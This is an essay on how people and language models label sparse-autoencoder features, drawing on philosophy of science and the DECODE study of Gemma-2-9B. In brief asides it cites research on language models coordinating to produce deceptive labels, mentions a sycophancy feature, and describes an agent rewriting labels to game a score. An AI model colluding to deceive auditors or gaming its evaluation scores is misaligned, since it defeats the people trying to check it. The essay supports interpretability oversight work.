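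The boldest claim is that beliefs alter perception itself. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing an ordinary red four of hearts, and said the card looked wrong only after repeated exposures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), Kuhn concluded that things look different to observers with different concepts.

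A more modest claim is that concepts limit what people can report. Someone examining a patient with a fever might report red spots, symptoms of measles or a case of measles. A person who has never heard of measles can report only the spots, however good their eyesight.

An observer's theory can also determine what they treat as relevant. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would measure the weight of the stone, the height it fell from and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would measure the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing.

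The physicist Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes of falling drops in 1875, and his drawings showed neat, symmetrical rays. When he switched to photography in 1894, the splashes turned out to be irregular. He went back to his old drawings and found some irregular splashes there too, which he had dismissed as accidents.

Labellers can easily repeat Worthington's mistake. Delphi's prompt allows the explainer to leave out uninformative examples, and an example that doesn't fit will look uninformative to anyone who has already settled on a pattern.

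### How far perception is insulated from belief

In *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), Jerry Fodor argued that philosophers had concluded too much from the psychology of perception. He accepted that seeing involves inference, since many different scenes could produce the same image on the retina. But he argued that for observation to depend on theory in the way Kuhn suggested, those inferences would also need access to everything the observer believes.

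Fodor's evidence against this is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People who know the lines are equal still see one as longer. He concluded that perception uses some built-in assumptions but is cut off from most of what a person believes. Two scientists with rival theories can therefore see the same thing.

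He made a similar point about speech. If listeners used all their expectations to identify words, they would struggle to understand a sentence about Piglet and Pooh in the middle of a philosophy lecture.

In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, Churchland (1988) replied that perception is much less insulated than this. People can switch at will between the two ways of seeing an ambiguous drawing, such as the one that looks like both a duck and a rabbit. People who wear lenses that turn their view upside down adjust in about a week, and are briefly disoriented again when they take the lenses off. Even the Müller-Lyer illusion seems to come from long experience with corners and edges, so Churchland expected that different training could remove it.

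Both sets of examples are convincing, but they concern different timescales. Learning a fact does not immediately change how the lines look, while weeks of practice can change how a whole scene looks. A labeller who has read thousands of feature pages has had that sort of practice.

Churchland's other argument matters more for labels. Even if everyone's perception did use the same fixed assumptions, those assumptions could be wrong, and the result would be "a universal dogmatism" instead of neutrality. Fodor could accept this, because he had defined neutrality as agreement between observers with different theories. Two people can use that kind of agreement to settle a dispute, but not to find an error they both make.

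The dispute is mainly about vision, but few labelling errors start there. A labeller can read "station" and "static" correctly and still not notice that "state" is missing. *Is perception informationally encapsulated?* (2001) distinguishes sensation, perception and observation, and labelling belongs with observation. The labeller's concepts and sense of what is relevant are therefore the most important influences.

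### Deciding which examples to discount

A label should not have to account for every detail of every example. Bogen and Woodward (1988) argued in *Saving the Phenomena* that scientific theories predict and explain phenomena, which are stable patterns that scientists infer from many data points. This contradicted the common view that theories predict and explain what people can perceive. For example, a theory of metals should explain why lead melts at about 327.5°C, which is a phenomenon, but it need not explain why one thermometer reading, which is a data point, was slightly high.

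The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bernard Katz's recordings of electrical activity in nerve fibres. Some of the signals came from vibrations caused by his teacher walking heavily up and down the stairs outside. Katz was right to ignore those signals and could explain why he did.

A labeller uses a feature's activation strengths on particular passages to infer the pattern in its activity across all text. One passage that doesn't fit a label need not refute it. But the labeller has to decide which passages to discount, and it is tempting to discount any that don't fit.

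The physicist Robert Millikan gave in to a similar temptation in 1912. He was measuring the charge of the electron with oil drops, and wrote "Publish" beside the data from one drop. When the charge he calculated from that data disagreed with his other results, he wrote "Won't work" beside the calculation. He never published the result or his reasons for leaving it out.

Labellers have less excuse than Katz for discounting a passage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that measurements inside a neural network are exact and reproducible. If a feature has a strength of 5 on "banana", it will have a strength of 5 every time. A stray activation may be unimportant, but it isn't caused by an outside disturbance. Most of the noise comes from the choice of passages, so scores can change a lot from one random draw to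 the next.

People with different theories can also agree on exact data. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier used the same test on samples of gas and reported the same water levels. Priestley thought the levels showed how much phlogiston the gas contained, while Lavoisier came to think they showed how much oxygen. Two labellers who disagree about a feature can likewise agree on its activations, and can test it on new text for which their labels predict different activations.

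It can be reasonable to rely on a theory while collecting evidence for it. Millikan assumed that every electron has the same charge, but as Woodward pointed out, his experiment could have shown that there was no single value. A labelling procedure should likewise be able to show that a feature has no pattern. When Jermyn scored features at Anthropic, he could give a 0 if he found no pattern. An explainer that must return one phrase can't give that result, so having a label is no evidence that a feature has a pattern.

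### Why a list of examples looks like a category

The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity alone can't explain why people group things into a category, because any two things have countless properties in common. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than a tonne, and neither can hear. People need some background theory to decide which properties count, so similarity is often a result of seeing things as a category as well as a reason for doing so.

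One of their examples is a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. Onlookers may conclude that the guest is drunk, even though jumping into pools is not part of anyone's definition of drunkenness, because they know that alcohol affects judgement, which would explain the jump.

Suppose a feature's three strongest examples are about a poker game, a magician and a surprise party. A safety auditor could reasonably label the feature "deception", while someone who organises events could label it "entertainment". Both labels fit all three examples. Checking whether the feature responds to a report of tax fraud or a review of a concert would help distinguish them, but only someone who had thought of both labels would know to try this.

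Expectations can influence even experienced researchers. Some who expected a neuron to represent familiar objects thought it detected cats and cars, until one of them reinterpreted it as a detector of V shapes.

The patterns readers report can be real. In the BERT study, annotators seldom agreed that randomly chosen sentences shared a pattern, and the top sentences for random directions did resemble one another. But it would have been a mistake to assume that the model used this resemblance.

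### Translating an unknown language

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) explains that "stage in the life of a rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" also fit everything the linguist could observe. More pointing won't help, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also stages and parts of one.

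Quine's problem goes further than Goodman's riddle. A sentence about Olympic athletes written in Cyrillic can test whether a feature's label should be "Olympic athletes" or "Olympic athletes, in a common script", but no sentence can separate "rabbits" from "undetached rabbit parts". An auditor can ignore rival labels that agree on every possible case, because they would lead to the same decisions.

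Quine's linguist will probably write "rabbit", since that is what an English speaker would say. This habit works well between people. Rane and colleagues note that one person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, but their experiences are similar enough for them to talk about apples. They argue that people can't yet assume the same of an AI system, even if it uses English fluently.

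One image classifier learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the animals. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) compares it to Quine's linguist, who has to translate an unknown language by observing when its speakers use each word. If every wolf in the classifier's training pictures stands in snow, it can't learn from them whether "wolf" refers to the animal or the snow. Someone who labels the classifier's units then has to translate again. They see a wolf in every picture that activates the unit and write "wolves", so the label hides the classifier's mistake.

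Demichelis concludes that interpretations of such systems will always be partial and that full transparency can't be achieved. The wolf example supports only a weaker conclusion, that a labeller's first translation is likely to be the one that suits people. A picture of snow without a wolf would expose the error, so the example doesn't show that full transparency is impossible.

### Working out what a system believes

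Other philosophers extended Quine's problem from words to minds. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter with no prior knowledge of a person's beliefs or meanings could work out both from behaviour alone. David Lewis replied a year later with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version for AI. The interpreter works out a system's beliefs and goals from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. If the system has no mind, the interpreter looks for states that play a similar role. This interpreter is better placed than Karl's, because researchers can record every activation and rerun the system in different conditions.

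Chalmers allows that some features may stand for whole propositions, or for attitudes such as goals, but he thinks sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts. Features for "kill" and "humans" might both be active when a system represents "kill humans" and when it represents "don't kill humans". Either thought could be a goal, a belief, or something the system is only supposing. The two labels alone can't distinguish these cases, so an auditor who fills in the rest is relying on expectation.

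A label can also suggest that a model has a concept of something when it only has a habit of doing it. Anthropic found a "sycophancy" feature in its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

He is also uneasy that Claude itself made many of the judgements in that study, including whether a given text or picture was about a bridge. Just under half of the 34 million features seemed interpretable, but if Claude's concepts differ from people's, its labels could hide the difference.

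### Three experts and 16,384 features

The DECODE study by Kim and colleagues provides some direct evidence of how machine-written labels affect people. Three interpretability experts used the DECODE system to judge every feature in an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of its activation range. It also came with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each with detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. DECODE grouped similar phrases from the three labels and showed one phrase to represent each group.

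The experts had between one and three years of experience in interpretability. Each worked for about two hours and made 138 to 168 judgements by hand. Some were about pairs of features, and others sent a feature on to a later stage, so only 85 to 106 features per expert received a final verdict by hand. A classifier extended these verdicts to the rest, which was more than 99% of the total:

| Verdict | Expert 1: by hand → total | Expert 2: by hand → total | Expert 3: by hand → total |
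|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 41 → 8,403 (51%) | 40 → 7,567 (46%) | 61 → 7,319 (45%) |
| No coherent pattern | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |
| Labels missed a surface pattern, such as spelling | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Labels missed a topic or context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |

The main result is that the labels explained about half of the features well, and that most of the others seemed to have no pattern to explain. The totals for the rarer faults are very unreliable. Expert 1 found three features whose labels missed a surface pattern, from which the classifier produced a total of 70. Expert 3 found four, and the classifier's total was 820.

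For everything except split concepts, the classifier used 11 numbers for each feature and not the text of the examples. These numbers summarised the label scores, the agreement between explainers and the feature's activity. Expert 1 disregarded the scores and Expert 3 said they had little influence, so the classifier had to reproduce human judgements from information that two of the three experts had largely ignored. The "45 to 51% well explained" result also depends partly on automatic scores and agreement between models, which the experts were there to check.

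The experts' verdicts agreed moderately to substantially, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two experts agree on 75% of features and would agree on 45% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.55. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained instead of patternless. Only 33 features received a final verdict by hand from more than one expert, so few of their judgements could be compared directly.

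To test the verdicts, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 each labelled these features without seeing the experts' verdicts. The researcher then consulted the model's written reasons before choosing the final labels. The set therefore records one informed person's judgment, which the model may have influenced, and Kim and colleagues say it is not an independent ground truth.

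The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five categories with equal weight. The classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining everyone's verdicts gave 0.62. Most of the improvement over the classifier came from replacing its verdicts with ones made by hand, which produced a net gain of 158 correct answers. Majority voting where experts had judged the same feature added only nine.

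Even so, experts were better than automatic scores at recognising features with no pattern. A rule based on scores alone identified only 10% of the features labelled patternless in the reference set, and passed 58% of them as well explained. Experts identified 67% to 87%, depending on the session. The rule was better at recognising features that were well explained (84%, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts), so the experts were stricter overall.

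### Reading the machine's phrase first

Expert 2 read the machine's phrases before the examples. For feature 10361, the phrase was the word "missing". The expert searched the examples for that word, found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the verdict. The same thing happened with two other features. Experts 1 and 3 usually formed their own idea from the examples first, and Kim and colleagues did not see this effect in either.

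Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives. Here the phrase led the expert to look for the word "missing" and overlook other ways of expressing the idea. This made the expert too reluctant to accept the machine's label, whereas one might expect anchoring to make a judge accept it too readily.

Expectations may have influenced the final verdict too. By the time Expert 2 noticed "citation omitted", they already knew that the feature was supposed to be about something missing. Someone who had never seen the label might have written "legal citations" or "editorial notes". Three cases from one person can't settle this, and Kim and colleagues did not assign the reading order at random. To measure the effect, researchers would need to show the same features to many judges and give half of them the label first.

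Expert 1's work on feature 582 suggests a better use for machine-written labels, as ideas to test against the examples. The expert could find no pattern in the examples and took a candidate label, "careful examination of records", from the machine's phrases. On a second look at the examples, the expert found several mismatches and rejected the candidate.

Scores had even less effect than labels. Only Expert 2 used them, and only to confirm favourable verdicts. The expert felt more confident when a score was high, and looked again when it was low but never changed the verdict as a result.

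### When language models agree

DECODE treats agreement between explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, much as social scientists have several people code the same interview. Its agreement score divides a weight of 1 equally among the phrases in each explainer's label, groups similar phrases, and then calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{|E_k| - 1}{N - 1}\,W_k$$

$N$ is the number of explainers, $|E_k|$ is the number who contributed to group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the group's phrases. Suppose one explainer writes "missing items" and "legal citations", a second writes "absence", and a third writes "things left out". The first explainer's phrases each have a weight of 0.5, and the other two phrases each have a weight of 1. All three explainers contributed to the group about absence, so it adds its full weight of 2.5. Only one explainer mentioned legal citations, so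 that group adds nothing. The score is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

Nothing in the formula refers to the feature's activity. If all three explainers make the same mistake in similar words, the score is 1.

Agreement among explainers is stronger evidence that a label is right if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three explainers chooses between the right label and one plausible wrong one, and is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time. So when all three agree, they are right in 34.3 out of 37 cases, or about 93%.

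Now suppose that on half of the features, their shared background leads all three to the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. They will agree much more often, but when they agree, they will be right only 76% of the time. If their shared background determines every answer, three labels are no more reliable than one.

Explainer models are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same public text, from which they learn the same vocabulary. If a feature's pattern has no common English name, every explainer may choose the closest common word instead. Churchland's objection to Fodor applies here, because models with the same assumptions can agree without being right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases, and cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

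Llama read the same examples as the experts, while the GPT and Gemini labels came from Neuronpedia and were generated from different inputs. Agreement among the three explainers therefore gives some protection against a misleading set of examples, but less against the possibility that all three lack words for a concept.

Kim and colleagues added scores as a second check, but Llama wrote a third of the labels and also did the scoring for both tests that needed a language model. They argue that yes-or-no questions leave less room for favouritism than open-ended ratings. That seems right, but a model could still interpret a vague word in the same idiosyncratic way when it writes a label and when it applies one.

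One way to measure the problem would be to give several explainer models the same sets of randomly chosen passages. There would be no feature to describe, so if the models often agreed on a label, the agreement would have to come from the models themselves or from chance resemblances in the text.

Disagreement between explainer models is easier to interpret than agreement. If one model labels a feature "legal citations" and another labels it "weather", at least one has missed something. Comparing labels from different models is therefore more useful for deciding which labels to doubt than which to trust.

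### Examples before labels

Kim and colleagues recommend that people study the evidence before they see the machines' output. This takes almost no effort and would probably have helped Expert 2. Neuronpedia and similar sites could hide a feature's label until the reader has typed in a guess.

Hiding the label does not remove other cues. DECODE outlines words that recur in the examples, which draws attention to some patterns and away from others. When labellers compare pairs of features, it shows the highest-scoring label above the examples. It also charts the verdicts so far, and Expert 2 said that seeing this chart prompted them to look for more features of one rare kind.

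People also bring their own expectations, which a website can't remove by hiding the label. Expert 3 found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Someone looking for a shared meaning can study every example before seeing the label and still miss that each one ends in "u".

### Judges who don't know the answer

In the 1920s, the laboratories of Hans Pettersson in Vienna and Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge disagreed about whether certain elements gave off particles when bombarded. Observers watched a screen for faint flashes, and Pettersson's assistants saw flashes where Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, visited Vienna and secretly switched between normal conditions and a setup where no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at almost the same rate in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,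 both sides then agreed to reject Pettersson's data.

Labelling studies can use the same design. Judges would see a mixture of real features and decoys, such as random directions or real features with shuffled labels, without knowing which was which. How often they find patterns in the decoys shows how much of their success on the real features to discount. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran such a test on BERT, and judges found patterns in the decoys as often as in the neurons. Some decoy labels should be almost right, because unrelated ones are too easy to reject.

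Blinding judges to a pattern's source prevents them from favouring the answer they hope for, but it doesn't give them a word for the pattern if they all lack one. A language model acting as a blind judge has the same limitation, and may lack the same concepts as the model that wrote the label.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Expert 2 had difficulty with "missing" partly because the word had no fixed scope. If the expert had decided beforehand whether "citation omitted" would count as a match, the two verdicts could not have differed on that point. A labeller can write down in advance which new sentences should activate the feature, how strong the activation must be to count, and what result would show that the label is wrong. Expert 3 asked for a way to try custom text in DECODE for much the same reason.

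Fixing the label before the test also prevents a subtler error. Suppose a labeller tests six new sentences, and a label that is no better than a guess has an even chance of being right about each. Such a label will get all six right only once in 64 times. If the labeller can keep rewriting the label after seeing the results, and tries 45 versions that amount to separate guesses, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is

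$$1 - \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^{45} \approx 0.51$$

An automated agent that rewrites its label dozens of times to raise its score risks choosing one that fits only the sentences used for scoring. Testing the final label on sentences that weren't used to choose it guards against this.

Labellers should separately test the passages that don't fit a label. Physicists use general relativity to extract gravitational-wave signals from their data, and then use those signals to test the theory. As one safeguard, they subtract the predicted signal and check whether what remains looks like noise. A labeller could similarly remove every passage that fits the label and give the rest to someone who hasn't seen the label. For the neuron that responds mainly to Colorado, that reader might notice the tornadoes in the remaining passages.

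All of these tests depend on someone thinking of the right alternative. An auditor who has considered only "deception" and "entertainment" will choose sentences that separate those two. If the feature is active on descriptions of people watching other people, as at a poker table, a magic show or a surprise party, both labels may fail the test, and the auditor won't learn from either failure what to try next.
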